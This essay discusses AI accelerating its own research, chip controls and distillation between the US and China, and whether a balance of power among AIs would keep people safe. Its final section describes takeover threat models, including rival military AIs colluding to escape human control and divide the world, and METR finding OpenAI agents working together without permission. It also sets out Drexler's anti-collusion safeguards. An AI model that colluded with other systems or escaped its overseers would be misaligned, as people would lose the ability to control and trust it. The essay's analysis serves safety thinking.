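### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence about unreleased models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and its researchers guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI itself.

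The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a drop to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Well-specified tasks are also easier to improve on than messy ones because a computer can grade them.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that ideas spread easily between laboratories, and it is trying to prevent this. The public can also learn about progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's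 Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from both better software and more chips. If each had contributed half and the supply of chips kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

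Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, and guesses that it is now about ten because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. She thinks that if the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

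Whether rival systems could restore a balance depends mainly on whether the speed-up in AI progress compounds. A one-time speed-up resembles the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, while one that keeps increasing resembles *dx/dt* = *x*², where the growth rate rises with *x*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as moderate evidence for a self-reinforcing acceleration but concluded that "it could still go either way". He thinks it plausible that the number of chips needed for experiments will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

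OpenAI's data are just as hard to interpret. In November 2026 the company published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

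This could be the start of a feedback loop, but *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall came from a company catching up, as the case for a new balance predicts. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output.

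Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but that people remained involved, and it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. In November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

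These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI can greatly speed up some stages of research while the slowest stage limits overall progress. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure comparable with METR's. Still, Google caught up with OpenAI's best public model in a period when Google's own report found no overall speed-up. A laboratory could evidently keep up in 2026 without a feedback loop, though perhaps not if a rival's loop becomes much stronger.

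### Chips, distillation and the gap between countries

American companies can all buy the same chips, but Chinese companies can't. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both ran the same model, the Chinese site could run about 7% as many copies. That would make it 26% as capable at *a* = 0.5, but only 8% at *a* = 0.95. The gap would matter much more for work that divides well, such as writing software, than for choosing a strategy. China also has other sites and can build more.

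Chinese companies have partly avoided the shortage by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

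*Distillation*, by contrast, helps followers catch up. A follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than working out independently how to produce them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

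Distillation can help a follower nearly match a model that the leader has released, but not one that the leader keeps to itself. The follower also still needs chips to run many copies of the result. If the most important systems stay inside the companies that built them, distillation will do less to preserve a balance than it does now.

Amodei favours chip controls because he regards chips as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. In early 2026 he thought China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that someone would probably build the country of geniuses in that time. He has a commercial interest in restrictions on Anthropic's competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Chip controls are meant to prevent parity between the two countries. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to be far enough ahead in AI to contain autocracies, and he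 fears what the Chinese government would do if it took the lead.

He mentions one way AI could spread despite such controls. Some countries without leading AI companies host large data centres, and their governments could seize them and use the models running there. A government that did this would gain a large workforce of AI copies, but not the ability to develop better models. If progress were fast, its country would keep its advantage over countries with no AI but fall steadily further behind the leaders.

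### Whom a balance among AIs would protect

People might not be safe even if nobody gained a runaway lead in AI. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky grants that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. But he thinks it fails if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to combine against humanity. The outcome would then depend less on how many companies or governments own AI than on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with humanity's. Even systems that people had bought for protection might join the other AIs in attacking them.

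Planned Obsolescence describes how this could happen between rival armies. The American and Chinese armed forces might each come to depend entirely on AI for protection from the other. Developers would probably train both systems in similar ways, which could give both an incentive to escape human control. Even without a shared goal, each system might prefer an agreement with its rival to divide the world if it expected to achieve none of its goals while people were in charge.

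Such an agreement would be risky for both systems, because either could betray the other to its human owners and neither could be sure the other would keep its promises afterwards. The engineer K. Eric Drexler relies on difficulties like these in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022). He argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding by using many systems with different abilities, knowledge and tasks, and by limiting what they can communicate to one another. Some systems could then check the work of others, even if people didn't fully trust any of them.

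Diversity among AI systems matters more here than their number. Suppose 100 AI systems must all keep a plot secret, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 systems, it falls below 1%. But if the systems are identical copies that always decide alike, the chance is 99% however many there are.

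Real systems would fall between these extremes. Chen's results suggest that using several developers' models reduces the overlap without removing it. The agents that METR found working together without permission all belonged to OpenAI. This finding is evidence that agents from one developer can collude, but it doesn't show that systems from rival developers would.

Drexler's approach also depends on how people use the systems. Plotters may need only the few systems that control weapons or data centres, and they could avoid any system that seemed likely to report them. A warning is useful only if people believe it in time to act. One company or government could arrange for different systems to inspect each other, but two hostile armies would probably not let each other's AI examine their secret plans.

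It also requires more than one developer with a capable system. Planned Obsolescence warns that if one company pulled far ahead, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's model). Keeping several companies level would provide independent inspectors, but the newsletter points out that a tight race also leaves each company less time to make its own systems safe, which could make every system more dangerous.

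Companies might ease this conflict by slowing down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to go on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore pull ahead in that stage without reaching a limit based on loss alone.

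Amodei raises a different problem, which could arise even if every AI obeyed its owner. If several powers had equally good AI, none might be able to conquer the others, yet each could repress its own people. He compares the result to the rival empires of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens would have no powerful AI of their own, so they would lose the rough equality that had let people resist states and would find it very hard to overthrow their rulers.

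Amodei thinks democracies would be vulnerable too, because a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones without willing soldiers. He therefore wants firm bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and closer oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

These limits would be especially important if his coalition of democracies became as dominant as he hopes, because no outside power could then restrain it. Its members might restrain one another, but only if each had AI that the others couldn't switch off. Citizens would likewise need AI that their own governments couldn't switch off in order to resist them. Openly available models would help, but citizens would also need enough computing power to run them, which a government that controlled the large data centres could deny them.
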